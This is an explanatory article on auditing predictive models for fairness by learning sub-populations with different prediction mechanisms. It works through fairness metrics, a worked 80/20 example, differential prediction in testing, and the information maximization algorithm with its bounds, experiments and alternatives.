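# Auditing Algorithmic Fairness with Learned Sub-Populations That Differ in How Outcomes Are Predicted

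## Why a model can look fair on average and still fail a group

An algorithmic fairness audit examines whether a predictive model works equally well for different groups of people. Banks use predictive models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, and universities and employers use them to estimate how well an applicant will perform. These models are already routine in medicine. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) cites an estimate that 65% of US hospitals used tools based on them in 2023.

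The usual audit compares a model's errors across a short list of groups chosen in advance, such as men and women. An auditor can instead use an algorithm to search the data for groups that differ in how the inputs relate to the outcome, called learned sub-populations, and then compare the model's errors across them. *Predictive Heterogeneity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) proposes this kind of audit in a short passage on fairness.

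### Predictive models and aggregate fairness metrics

A predictive model is a rule that turns recorded facts about a person, the inputs X, into a prediction of an outcome Y. Fitting one requires a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. For a numerical outcome such as a college grade, the common choice is the squared difference between outcome and prediction, and its average over people is the mean squared error. For a yes-or-no outcome, the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and its average is the error rate. Training selects, from the models the developer allows, the one with the lowest average loss on the training data. Developers often fit a single model, called a pooled model, to everyone.

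Aggregate fairness metrics compare the predictions across a few groups named in advance. The groups usually come from a sensitive feature, a characteristic such as sex, ethnicity or religion on which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. Four of these metrics are common. For a model that scores loan applicants and recommends everyone above a threshold, they work as follows:

- Demographic parity holds when the model recommends the same share of men as of women. The actual outcomes play no part in it.
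- Equalized odds holds when the model recommends the same share of men and women among the applicants who would repay, and also the same share among those who would default.
- Calibration within groups holds when a score matches the observed frequency in each group. Of the women with a score of 0.7, 70% repay, and so do 70% of the men with that score.
- Equal accuracy, which appears as accuracy parity in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025), holds when the error rate is the same for men and women.

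A model generally cannot satisfy all of these at once. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) discusses the case in which the outcome is more frequent in one group than in another. A model that predicts well for each group will then be calibrated within groups but will generally violate demographic parity and equalized odds. Auditors therefore have to choose a metric, and much of the fairness literature is about that choice.

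The choice of groups gets less attention, although all of these metrics depend on it. Neher and Wolfson point out that checking pre-defined groups may overlook disparities in less obvious ones, such as people with an earlier cancer diagnosis or girls under 18. Debelak (2026) explains more generally in *FairTree* that comparing existing groups can miss a change in a model's performance that does not follow their boundaries. For example, the error rate for women is an average over all women. If the model works well for most women and badly for some, and the same is true of men in the same proportion, women and men have the same average error rate.

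### Different inputs and different mechanisms

Two groups can differ in their inputs X or in their prediction mechanism, which is the distribution of the outcome Y given X. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of death from age. If one hospital has older patients than another, but patients of the same age run the same risk in both, only the inputs differ. If the patients have the same ages in both hospitals, but a 60-year-old runs twice the risk in one of them, the mechanism differs.

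Pfohl and colleagues call the difference in inputs covariate shift and the difference in mechanism outcome shift. Under covariate shift, P(X | A) varies across groups, where A is the group, while P(Y | X, A) = P(Y | X). Under outcome shift, P(Y | X, A) varies across groups while P(X | A) is the same for all of them. Real groups can differ in both ways.

Under covariate shift, where groups differ only in their inputs, the best possible model for the whole population is also the best possible model for each group, so knowing a person's group doesn't improve predictions. When groups differ in how outcomes depend on those inputs, the best pooled model is not the best for every group, and a model that also uses group membership should predict better.

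Groups with the same mechanism can have different error rates. Suppose that an event has a probability of 10% for people of type a and 40% for people of type b, whatever their group. The prediction with the fewest errors is "no event" for everyone, which is wrong for 10% of type a and 40% of type b. A group that is 90% type a and 10% type b then has an error rate of 13%, while a group that is half type a and half type b has an error rate of 25%. No model could reduce this gap of 12 percentage points by predicting more accurately from the same information. A performance gap, the difference between groups in a chosen performance measure, therefore does not prove that the mechanisms differ. A poorly chosen model can also cause a gap. If the true relation is a curve and the developer fits a straight line, the line will fit best where most of the people are, and a group with unusual inputs will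 get worse predictions even though it shares the mechanism.

Liu and Cui (2025), in *Data Heterogeneity Modeling for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, review one attempt to measure differences in mechanism, using relative regret. This is the error that a model trained on one population makes in a second population, divided by the lowest error any model of the same type could reach there, minus 1. A value near zero means that the model performs almost as well in the second population as any model of its type could. The values were small for widely used tabular benchmarks but varied a lot across seven settings in a newer benchmark, with tasks such as predicting income, insurance and accidents. Standard test data may therefore give developers little practice with differences in mechanism. Because researchers picked the seven settings, the results do not establish how often such differences occur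 in deployed systems.

When groups differ in how their outcomes are predicted, the inputs are often missing something. Pfohl and colleagues represent outcome shift by an unobserved factor that affects the outcome and is more common in some groups than in others. For example, Neher and Wolfson explain that if doctors systematically give an effective treatment to one group, the model will seem to overestimate that group's risk, because fewer of its members will suffer the event than their scores suggest. Including treatment in the inputs might remove this difference, since a prediction mechanism always depends on which inputs are recorded.

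### An example with two mechanisms

An audit by sex can completely miss a difference in mechanism, as a small example shows. Let X be a single number for each person, with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome Y equals X for 80% of people and −X for the other 20%. Each mechanism is as common among men as among women, and X has the same distribution regardless of sex or mechanism. A developer fits a single straight line to everyone's data.

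The average of Y is 0, so the best line passes through the origin and the developer only has to find its slope b. For someone in the majority the error is X − bX = (1 − b)X. Since X has variance 1, the mean squared error in the majority is (1 − b)². In the minority the error is −X − bX = −(1 + b)X, with a mean square of (1 + b)². Over everyone this makes

MSE(b) = 0.8(1 − b)² + 0.2(1 + b)².

The derivative is zero at the minimum, so 0.8(1 − b) = 0.2(1 + b) and b = 0.6. The mean squared error is then 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 2.56 = 0.64.

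| Group | Mean squared error of the pooled model |
|---|---|
| Men | 0.64 |
| Women | 0.64 |
| People with Y = X (80%) | 0.16 |
| People with Y = −X (20%) | 2.56 |

The error gap between the sexes is zero, but errors differ by a factor of 16 between mechanisms. Predicting 0 for everyone, without using X, has a mean squared error of 1, which is lower than the model's error for the minority.

The other metrics do not help either. Suppose the developer recommends everyone with a positive prediction, a positive Y counts as success, and X is distributed symmetrically around 0 and never exactly 0. The developer then recommends half of the men and half of the women, so demographic parity holds. In both sexes, the developer recommends 80% of those who would succeed and 20% of those who would not, so equalized odds holds. The error rate is 20% for men and for women. The predictions are also calibrated,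 because the average outcome among people with X = x is 0.8x − 0.2x = 0.6x, which equals the prediction. The model therefore satisfies all four metrics by sex, even though the recommendations are right for everyone in the majority and wrong for everyone in the minority.

An audit by sex can also mislead when the minority mechanism is moderately more common in one sex. Suppose there are as many men as women, and the minority mechanism applies to 10% of the men and 30% of the women. The pooled slope is still 0.6, but the mean squared error is now 0.40 for men and 0.88 for women. The audit finds this gap, a ratio of 2.2, but misses most of the difference in error between the two mechanisms. It also suggests a problem for women in general, although 70% of them get good predictions.

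The slope of 0.6 is a compromise that favors the majority, because every person has the same weight in the average loss. Starting from a slope of 0, a small increase helps each member of the majority as much as it hurts each member of the minority, but the majority has four times as many people, so the average loss falls. It keeps falling until the minority's errors are four times as large as the majority's (1.6 against 0.4 for someone with X = 1). At that point, the squared loss's heavier penalty on large errors offsets the difference in numbers. Absolute error has no such offset, so the best slope is 1, which fits the majority perfectly and doubles the minority's error compared with predicting 0.

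For any minority share p, the same calculation gives a slope of 1 − 2p and an overall mean squared error of 4p(1 − p).

| Minority share | Pooled slope | Overall error | Majority error | Minority error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 2.56 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 3.24 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 3.61 |

As the minority gets smaller, the overall error falls and the minority's error rises. A developer who watches only the overall error would think the model was improving. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, warn more generally that optimizing average prediction alone can conceal errors for a small subgroup.

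More data of the same kind would not solve the problem, because the slope would still be 0.6 with ten times as many people. A more flexible model would not help either, because 0.6x is already the best prediction from X alone under squared error. This differs from the more familiar case in which a model does badly for a minority because it had too few examples to learn from.

The example is extreme because its only input has opposite relations to the outcome in the two groups. Liu and colleagues ran a milder simulation with the same 80/20 split, using 10,000 training points and ten inputs. Most of the inputs had the same relation to the outcome in both groups, or none at all, but one had a strong positive relation in the majority and a strong negative one in the minority. Averaged over ten runs, ordinary linear regression on the pooled data had a mean squared error of 0.255 in the majority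 and 0.740 in the minority. The ratio is about 3 instead of 16, which makes sense because the stable inputs help predict the outcome in both groups.

### Differential prediction in testing

Psychologists compared how outcomes are predicted in different groups long before machine learning researchers did. Admission and employment tests came under public scrutiny soon after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in education and employment, according to *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018). *Test Bias* (Cleary, 1966), a report for the Educational Testing Service, defined test bias quantitatively. Under its definition, a test is biased against a group if predictions made from its scores are consistently too low for that group's members, and biased in the group's favor if they are consistently too high.

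Cleary compared Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT) scores with the college grades of Black and White students at three integrated colleges. The regression lines for the two groups did not differ significantly at the two eastern colleges. They did at the third college, in the southwest, where the test predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned.

The usual form of the test is a regression with a term for the group. Aguinis and Culpepper, in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, attribute it to the journal version of the study, Cleary (1968), and write it as

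Y = β₀ + β₁X + β₂M + β₃XM + e,

where X is the test score, Y is the later performance, e is the remaining error, and M is 1 for members of the group in question and 0 for everyone else. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, one line serves both groups. A nonzero β₂ means that the lines have different intercepts, so that with equal slopes the same score goes with a higher or lower performance by a constant amount. A nonzero β₃ means that the slopes differ, and the discrepancy then depends on the score. Psychologists call either result differential prediction, or predictive bias.

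In the 80/20 example, a regression with sex as M gives β₂ = β₃ = 0, which shows no difference between the sexes. With the minority mechanism as M, it gives β₁ = 1 and β₃ = −2. Only the difference in slope reveals the problem. The intercept does not differ, and the average error in the minority is zero because the predictions are too high for positive X and too low for negative X.

Differences in slope are also hard to detect. The chapter *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction*, from a National Academies book, examines a US employment test, the General Aptitude Test Battery. A committee compared how well the test predicted job performance, measured mostly by supervisors' ratings, for Black and nonminority workers in 72 studies, each with at least 50 workers from each group. The slopes differed significantly, at the 5% level, in only two studies, fewer than expected by chance alone.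 But the slope was steeper for nonminority workers in 47 of the studies and for Black workers in 25, and the average difference across all 72 was statistically significant. Most of the individual studies were too small to detect it.

Aguinis and Culpepper got a different result for college admissions, using far more data. They had records on 29,734 Black and 304,372 White students in 247 entering classes, and compared three models: one with a single line for both groups, one with separate intercepts, and one with separate intercepts and slopes. The model with separate intercepts and slopes fitted best in every class, and also in all 264 classes in which they compared Latinx and White students. This comparison tests whether the lines differ but doesn't measure by how much, which is the point in dispute. Dahlke and Sackett had concluded in 2022 that predictive bias is small and mostly consists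 of predictions that are too high for underrepresented groups.

Testing researchers also worked on some of today's machine learning metrics decades ago. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates in 1973, and Petersen and Novick considered what is now called equalized odds in 1976. In all of this work, the groups were known. M was a column in the data, or one the researcher could add, and researchers asked whether the intercept or the slope differed between its values.

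### The proposal to audit with learned sub-populations

Liu and colleagues treat M as unknown and estimate it. They define predictive heterogeneity as the largest gain in usable predictive information from splitting the data into sub-populations. Their information maximization (IM) algorithm searches for the split with the largest gain, using both the inputs and the recorded outcomes. It would need the outcomes in the 80/20 example because X has the same distribution under both mechanisms and cannot identify the minority by itself.

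In one of two proposed uses in fairness work, an auditor could calculate a given model's performance in each learned sub-population and treat the gap as a test of whether the model is fair. In the 80/20 example, if the search succeeded, the auditor would compare 0.16 with 2.56 instead of 0.64 with 0.64. The proposal does not address whether such a gap is unfair.

The other use is to find which features bring the most heterogeneity. Liu and colleagues do not say how to score a single feature, but one natural way is to split the data by that feature, fit a separate model to each part, and see how much the predictions improve. In the example, fitting separate lines for men and women would leave the error at 0.64, while fitting them for the two values of a feature that coincided with the mechanism would reduce it to 0, so that feature would rank first. If the top feature is sensitive, they advise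 avoiding its effects. If it is not, it may help developers build a better model.

The paper makes this proposal in two short paragraphs near the end and contains no fairness experiment that measures a performance gap across learned sub-populations. In the simulation with errors of 0.255 and 0.740, the researchers constructed the groups themselves to study how well models carry over to new populations. The closest thing to an audit is an experiment on US census income data, in which they split people into two learned sub-populations and compared the features that a separate linear model relied on in each.

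## How sub-populations with different prediction mechanisms are learned

An algorithm that looks for unrecorded groups needs a way to score each possible split of the data, and splits that separate people with different prediction mechanisms should score high. The IM algorithm of Liu and colleagues uses the gain in usable predictive information as the score.

### From mutual information to usable information

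Mutual information is the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. It builds on entropy, H(Y), which measures how uncertain Y is. A yes-or-no outcome has its highest entropy, ln 2 or about 0.69, when both answers are equally likely, and an entropy of 0 when the answer is certain. Mutual information is the average drop in entropy from learning X:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

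Splitting people into groups E changes the mutual information between X and Y by I(X; Y | E) − I(X; Y), where the first term is the average within the groups. Liu and colleagues call the largest such gain the interaction heterogeneity.

Mutual information is hard to estimate. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved that if a method's lower bound on mutual information is correct at least 99% of the time for any data distribution, the bound it computes from N samples will rarely exceed 2 ln N + 5, which is about 23 for 10,000 people. This is a serious limit when the true value is in the hundreds, but it doesn't matter for a yes-or-no outcome, where mutual information never exceeds 0.69.

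A more general problem is that mutual information counts relations that no available model could use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an intercepted encrypted message. The message has high mutual information with the sender's plans because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but a reader with an ordinary computer learns nothing from it.

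The 80/20 example, in which Y equals X for 80% of people and −X for the rest, is an extreme case. If X is continuous, knowing X narrows Y down to two exact values, so the mutual information between X and Y is infinite. It is also infinite within each group, so the gain from splitting is undefined (infinity minus infinity).

Xu and colleagues therefore measure only the information that a chosen set of models can use. The auditor first fixes this set, the predictive family V. Each model f in the family outputs a probability distribution for Y, written f[x] if the model receives the input x and f[∅] if it receives no input. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability (or, for a numerical outcome, the probability density) that the model gave to the actual outcome. The lowest average losses within the family, with and without the inputs, are

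H_V(Y | X) = inf E[−log f[X](Y)] and H_V(Y | ∅) = inf E[−log f[∅](Y)],

where inf denotes the lowest value over all f in V. The predictive V-information is the difference between them:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

The model family V must satisfy a condition called optional ignorance. If a model in V can output some distribution, V must also contain a model that always outputs that distribution, with or without an input. Access to X therefore never makes the best prediction worse, so V-information is never negative. Most common model families meet the condition because setting a model's input weights to zero makes it ignore the inputs. If V contains every possible model, V-information equals mutual information.

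If each linear model predicts a normal distribution with a variance of 1/2, centered on its line, the loss is the squared error plus a constant. The V-information is then the variance of Y minus the mean squared error of the best line. Xu and colleagues point out that this equals the variance of Y times R², the share of the variance that a regression explains. In the 80/20 example, Y has a variance of 1 and the best pooled line has a mean squared error of 0.64, so the V-information is 0.36.

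### Predictive heterogeneity

Liu and colleagues extend V-information to data with groups. Within each group, they take the best model in the family with the inputs and the best without them, and average the losses over groups according to size. The conditional V-information is

I_V(X → Y | E) = H_V(Y | ∅, E) − H_V(Y | X, E).

Predictive heterogeneity is the largest gain from any allowed split:

sup I_V(X → Y | E) − I_V(X → Y),

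where sup denotes the highest value over the allowed splits E. A split can depend on the outcome as well as the inputs, and it can assign people to groups with probabilities instead of certainty.

In the 80/20 example, the best split separates the two mechanisms. Each group then has a variance of 1 and a line that fits perfectly, so the conditional V-information is 1 − 0 = 1. The predictive heterogeneity is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, which is exactly the error that the split removes. No split could add more, since the average variance within groups cannot exceed the total variance and the error cannot fall below zero. (Liu and colleagues use a variance of 1 for the predicted distribution, which halves all of these values but leaves the ranking of splits unchanged.)

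For any minority share, the predictive heterogeneity in this example equals the pooled model's overall error. It shrinks as the minority gets smaller, while the minority's errors grow. Because the measure is an average over everyone, it can be low even when the errors for a few people are very large.

Liu and colleagues prove that predictive heterogeneity is never negative and that allowing more kinds of splits never decreases it. For a categorical outcome, it cannot exceed H_V(Y | X), the loss that remains with the best pooled model, so no split can improve on a pooled model that already predicts perfectly.

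They also derive an approximate formula for a more realistic case. The outcome depends on an input S through a straight line plus a curve f(S), which linear models cannot represent. A second input Z equals r · f(S) plus some noise, and the factor r differs between groups. Linear models can use Z as a substitute for the curve, but the right coefficient depends on the group. If the noise in Z is negligible, the predictive heterogeneity for linear models is approximately

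(Var(r) / E[r²]) · E[f(S)²].

With r = 1 for 80% of people and r = −1 for the rest, the first factor is 0.64, as in the simple example. The second factor is the average square of the curve. If a straight line could represent the whole relation, this factor would be zero and Z would add nothing.

The measure therefore depends on the predictive family as well as on the population, and it can be high even when everyone has the same mechanism. Suppose that Y = |X| for everyone and that X is symmetric around 0. The best single line is flat and explains none of the variation in Y, while separate lines for negative and positive X fit perfectly. A search with linear models would find two groups only because one line cannot fit the bend in the true relation.

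Random noise can also produce groups. Liu and colleagues prove that the measure is zero for a single linear mechanism with independent noise, but only for splits into two groups that leave the noise independent of X within each group. Their algorithm does not impose this condition.

### The information maximization algorithm

The algorithm represents a split as a table of weights W, with a row for each of the N people and a column for each of the K groups. The entry w_ij is the probability that person i belongs to group j, and each row adds up to 1. The auditor chooses K in advance.

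The optimization has two levels. At the inner level, the algorithm fits a model to each group. The parameters θ_j of the model for group j minimize the weighted loss

Σ_i w_ij ℓ(f_θj(x_i), y_i),

so that people who probably belong to the group count the most. At the outer level, the algorithm changes the weights to minimize

(1/N) Σ_i Σ_j w_ij ℓ(f_θj(x_i), y_i) + U(W).

The first part is the average loss when each group uses its own model. The second, U(W), is a regularizer, a term that penalizes some solutions. The loss ℓ is squared error for regression and log loss for classification, and the regularizer also depends on the task. Let π_j be group j's share of the total weight.

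- For regression, U = Σ_j π_j (m_j − m)², where m_j is the average outcome in group j and m is the average over everyone. This is the variance of the group averages.
- For classification, U = −Σ_j π_j H_j, where H_j is the entropy of the outcomes in group j.

Both versions follow from the definition of predictive heterogeneity, which compares each group's model with the best prediction for that group that uses no inputs. In regression, that prediction's error is the variance within the group. The average variance within groups equals the total variance minus the variance of the group averages. Maximizing the information is therefore the same as minimizing the sum of the models' error and the variance of the group averages.

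Without the regularizer, the algorithm could reduce the loss to zero by sorting people by outcome. For example, it could put everyone who repaid a loan in one group and everyone who defaulted in the other. Each group's model could then ignore the inputs and always predict its group's outcome. The 80/20 example can show how the regularizer prevents this if X is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Y is then also 1 or −1, and an auditor can treat it as a number or as a category.

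| Split | Regression: error + U | Classification: log loss + U |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 + 0 = 0.64 | 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19 |
| By mechanism | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 − 0.69 = −0.69 |
| By outcome | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Lower totals are better. Splitting by mechanism and splitting by outcome both eliminate the loss. When everyone in a group has the same outcome, the inputs aren't needed to predict it. The regularizer makes splitting by outcome worse than not splitting at all, because it doesn't count reductions in loss that come from separating high outcomes from low ones. Groups can still have different average outcomes.

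The algorithm updates the weights by projected gradient descent. It calculates how the total would respond to a small change in each weight, steps in the direction that reduces the total, and moves each row to the nearest set of non-negative weights that add up to 1. The gradient has three parts: the effect on the regularizer, the loss of each person under each group's model, and the indirect effect of the weights on the fitted models. Liu and colleagues approximate the indirect effect by looking back over one training step. This effect is zero when the models are fully fitted, because a small change in a model's parameters no longer changes its weighted loss, so including it mainly corrects for models that have not finished training.

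For regression with fully fitted models, the step has a simple interpretation. Up to a common factor and a term that is the same for every group, the gradient for w_ij is

(y_i − f_θj(x_i))² − (y_i − m_j)².

For each person i and each group, the algorithm takes the squared error of the group's model and subtracts the squared error of predicting the group's average. It then shifts the person's weight toward the group whose model improves most on that group's own average.

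In the 80/20 example, suppose the starting weights happen to put slightly more of the majority in group 1, so the two fitted lines have slopes of 0.7 and 0.5. Both groups have an average outcome of 0. A majority member with X = 1 and Y = 1 has a squared error of 0.09 in group 1 and 0.25 in group 2, so it moves toward group 1. A minority member with X = 1 and Y = −1 has squared errors of 2.89 and 2.25, so it moves toward group 2. The slopes then move further apart, so the next step separates the mechanisms more strongly.

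If all the weights started at 1/2, both models would equal the pooled model and no weight would ever change. The search therefore has to start from unequal weights, and different starting points may lead to different groups. Liu and colleagues prove that the total's lowest possible value corresponds exactly to the predictive heterogeneity of the sample, but not that gradient descent reaches it.

The paper compares the algorithm's estimates with theoretical values in simulations. In two settings with different mechanisms, the estimates were close to the theoretical approximation, and both increased as the ratio of majority to minority went from 4:1 to 1:1. In a third setting, with a single linear mechanism and independent noise, the estimate approached zero as the sample grew. This third result is reassuring in practice but odd in theory, because if the weights can take any values, splitting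 people by whether X and the noise have the same sign would produce a gain that does not shrink with more data. The search apparently did not find the best split, which was helpful in this case.

The finished table covers only the people in the data. A new person's outcome is still unknown, so assigning them to a sub-population requires a rule that uses only the inputs, and no such rule exists in the 80/20 example.

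### Differences from expectation maximization and k-means

Statisticians have long worked on switching regression, the problem of fitting several regressions to data with no record of which one applies to each person. *Error Bounds for Piecewise Smooth and Switching Regression* (Lauer, 2017) lists several early solutions that use expectation maximization (EM). EM alternates between using the current models to calculate each person's probability of belonging to each group and refitting the models with those probabilities as weights. It aims to maximize the likelihood, the probability that the fitted mixture of models gives to the observed outcomes.

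Like EM, the IM algorithm combines weights with one model per group, but it maximizes information instead of likelihood. EM can calculate the probabilities for one person at a time, but the regularizer in the IM objective depends on the average or the entropy of a whole group, and therefore on everyone's weights at once. Liu and colleagues say this is why EM cannot solve their problem efficiently.

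The two objectives can also lead to different conclusions about whether there are groups. Suppose X and Y in the example are each either 1 or −1, and Y is treated as a category. A single model that gives a probability of 80% to Y = X has an average log loss of 0.50, and no mixture of models can do better without knowing the outcome. Adding a second group therefore does not improve the EM objective. Splitting people by whether Y equals X improves the IM objective by 0.50, although the same data could come from one mechanism with random exceptions. When X takes many values, the two lines become visible in the data, and EM can find them too.

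K-means, the best-known clustering algorithm, uses only the inputs to divide people into K clusters, so that each person is as close as possible to the center of their cluster. In the 80/20 example, it would separate low values of X from high ones, and both clusters would contain the same mixture of mechanisms. The best prediction in each would still be 0.6x, with an average error of 0.64.

Liu and colleagues compared IM and k-means on their simulation with ten inputs, one of which was related to the outcome in opposite directions in the majority and the minority. The IM groups followed the direction of this relation, while the k-means clusters did not. Retraining with equal weight on the two learned groups nearly closed the performance gap when the groups came from IM but widened it when they came from k-means.

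### How much data the estimate needs

A sample can suggest more or less heterogeneity than the population really has. Liu and colleagues give a bound on this error. They assume that log f[x](y) always lies between −B and B. With a probability of at least 1 − 2(K + 1)δ, the difference between the predictive heterogeneity of the sample and that of the population is then at most

4(K + 1) R_N(G) + 2(K + 1) B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N).

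Here δ sets the confidence level and R_N(G) is the Rademacher complexity of a class of functions G. The bound widens with more groups and larger possible losses, and both terms are supposed to shrink as the sample grows.

With two groups and δ set to 0.01, the bound holds with 94% confidence. If the outcome is yes-or-no and the models' probabilities stay between 1% and 99%, B is about 4.6. The second term is then 0.84 for 10,000 people. Predictive heterogeneity cannot exceed 0.69 for a yes-or-no outcome, so the bound is not useful at this sample size. For a million people, the term is 0.08.

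The first term measures how well the functions in G can match random noise. Suppose each person i is assigned a fair coin flip σ_i, equal to 1 or −1. The Rademacher complexity is the expected value of the highest average of σ_i g(x_i, y_i) that any function g in G can reach for a given set of flips. For simple classes it falls in proportion to 1/√N, because a function with few adjustable parameters cannot match thousands of coin flips. Liu and colleagues state that the complexity of G falls at this rate.

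This bound extends one by Xu and colleagues for V-information, in which the class contains only the functions log f[x](y). They show that the error falls as 1/√N for linear models. The extended version multiplies each function by q(x, y), the probability that a person with inputs x and outcome y belongs to a particular group. The theorem allows any q with values between 0 and 1.

This freedom prevents the complexity from shrinking. Fix one model f, and suppose that no two people have the same inputs and outcome. For any set of coin flips, there is a function q that equals 1 for everyone whose product σ_i log f[x_i](y_i) is positive, and 0 for everyone else. All the positive products count and the negative ones disappear. Each product has an even chance of being positive, so

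R_N(G) ≥ ½ E|log f[X](Y)|.

The right-hand side does not include the sample size. For a yes-or-no outcome, it equals half the model's average log loss. With two groups, the first term of the bound multiplies this by 12, so the bound is at least six times the average loss. Since the predictive heterogeneity cannot exceed the lowest average loss in the family, the bound is always larger than the quantity it is meant to constrain, even with unlimited data.

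Restricting membership solves this problem. If there are M possible combinations of inputs and outcome, only M values of q need to be set, and the complexity is at most B√(M/N). With ten yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no outcome, M is 2,048, so the complexity is at most about 0.45B for 10,000 people and 0.045B for a million.

Lauer's bounds for switching models cover two other restrictions. If a classifier assigns people to groups from their inputs, the classifier's complexity adds to that of the models. With linear classifiers and linear models, the total falls like √(ln N / N), slightly slower than the rate for a single model. If each person instead belongs to whichever model fits them best, the models determine the membership, so no free function q remains. For linear models, the error then falls like 1/√N and grows in proportion to the number of groups. *Risk Bounds for Learning Multiple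 Components with Permutation-Invariant Losses* (Lauer, 2019) shows that certain penalties on the models weaken or remove this dependence on the number of groups.

A similar argument rescues the rate for the IM objective, at least in regression with linear models. The variance within group j is the lowest mean squared distance of its outcomes from any single number c_j. Using this fact, the conditional V-information of the best split in the sample can be written as

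max_θ min_c (1/N) Σ_i max_j [(y_i − c_j)² − (y_i − f_θj(x_i))²].

For fixed models, the objective is linear in the weights and convex in c, so we can maximize over the weights and minimize over c in either order. The best weights then put each person in the group with the largest bracketed term. This eliminates the weights and leaves only K models and K numbers to estimate. If the inputs, outcomes and coefficients are bounded, the error falls like 1/√N. The published proof does not establish this claimed rate, but the rate is correct under these bounds.

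In *Measure the Predictive Heterogeneity*, the conference version of the work, Liu, Wu and colleagues describe the estimate as reliable even in high dimensions. This is plausible for linear models, because Lauer's bound depends on the size of the inputs and coefficients and not directly on the number of inputs. But such a guarantee covers only the predictive heterogeneity score. An auditor also needs to know who belongs to which group, and two quite different splits can have almost the same score.

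### Tests against known groups

Liu and colleagues checked the learned groups on data where they already knew of a relevant division. In one test, the task was to predict crop yields around the world from each place's longitude and latitude and its 2018 weather (average temperature, humidity, wind speed, and number of rainy days). They included only places that mainly grow wheat or rice, and withheld the crop type from the algorithm. Since weather affects the two crops differently, a successful search should separate them.

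With small neural networks as the predictive family and K = 2, a map of the learned groups looked much like a map of the wheat and rice regions. The researchers attribute the differences, including those on the Tibetan Plateau, to missing inputs such as altitude and population density. Liu and Cui later called the match compelling evidence that the method captures distinct mechanisms.

The maps are limited evidence that the method grouped places by how outcomes are predicted. The researchers compared the maps by eye and did not report what share of places ended up in the right group. Wheat and rice also grow in different parts of the world, and the inputs included each place's coordinates and climate, so a method that only grouped nearby or climatically similar places might have produced a similar map. Running k-means on the same inputs would have tested this, but the researchers made that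 comparison only on other data.

The second test used Waterbirds, a standard set of images for studying misleading correlations. The task is to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, but in a minority of images the backgrounds are reversed. A model that relies on the background therefore does well on most images and badly on the minority.

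The researchers ran the algorithm with ResNet18, a common image-recognition network, and again set K = 2. They drew 50 random images of each type of bird from each learned group. In one group, most birds had the usual background, while in the other, most landbirds were on water and most waterbirds were on land. K-means would be unlikely to find this division, since the division depends on how the background relates to the label. As with the crops, the paper shows examples but gives no accuracy figure.

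In Waterbirds, unlike in the 80/20 example, the bird is visible in every image, and the same features distinguish a waterbird from a landbird whatever the background. A network that recognized every bird would have no remaining loss, and the predictive heterogeneity would be zero. The learned groups therefore depend on a network that has not fully learned to recognize the birds and still benefits from the background. They separate images on which this shortcut works from those on which it fails, which is useful for an audit, but the full relation between image and label is the same in both groups.

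An experiment with handwritten digits gave a similar result. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The researchers randomly flipped 20% of the labels, then colored the digits so that the color agreed with the resulting label in 85% of the images. The learned groups reflected whether color and label agreed. Because some labels were flipped, a digit's shape could not predict its label perfectly, and color provided information about the label that shape did not.

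## Other ways to find the groups

The IM algorithm is one of several ways to find groups for an audit. Some other methods also look for differences in mechanism. Others look for people on whom an existing model makes large errors, group people by their inputs, or check a very large number of groups defined by sensitive features. These methods can return quite different groups from the same data. In the 80/20 example, where Y equals X for most people and −X for the rest, several of them find nothing.

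### Mixtures of regressions

A mixture of regressions assumes that each person belongs to one of several hidden groups and that each group has its own regression line. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity*, use such a mixture to protect groups that nobody has named. In the linear version of their method, ROME, a person's sensitive features S affect which group they are likely to belong to. The probability of belonging to group j is

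p_j(S) = exp(γ_j · S) / Σ_k exp(γ_k · S),

and the outcome in group j is normally distributed around the line ω_j · X. Expectation maximization (EM) fits the model. It calculates each person's membership probabilities from their sensitive features and from how well each line fits their outcome:

w_ij = p_j(S_i) ℓ_ij / Σ_k p_k(S_i) ℓ_ik, where ℓ_ij = exp(−½ (Y_i − ω_j · X_i)²).

Suppose EM has found the two correct lines in the 80/20 example, and that S is uninformative, so everyone starts with an 80% probability of being in the majority. Someone with X = 2 and Y = −2 is far from the majority's line, and the formula gives them a 99.9% probability of being in the minority. For someone with X = 0.5 and Y = −0.5, the probability is only 29%, because the two lines are close together there and the formula assumes a noise variance of 1. An audit with a mixture should therefore keep the probabilities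 instead of assigning everyone to their most likely group.

ROME was built for training, so it also combines the group models into a single prediction that limits how poorly it performs for the worst-off group. In the 80/20 example, the combination weights X and −X equally, so it predicts 0 for everyone. This lowers the minority's mean squared error from 2.56 to 1 but raises the majority's from 0.16 to 1. An auditor only needs the groups and can skip this step.

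The linear version worked in simulations with 8,000 people in four groups, even though the researchers started it with half the people in the wrong group. Its estimated coefficients were close to the true ones, and the error in the worst-off group was 11% lower than with pooled regression. It did much worse on three real datasets, which covered law students, crime in US communities, and US census data, where it sometimes failed to converge or converged to groups with nearly identical regression lines.

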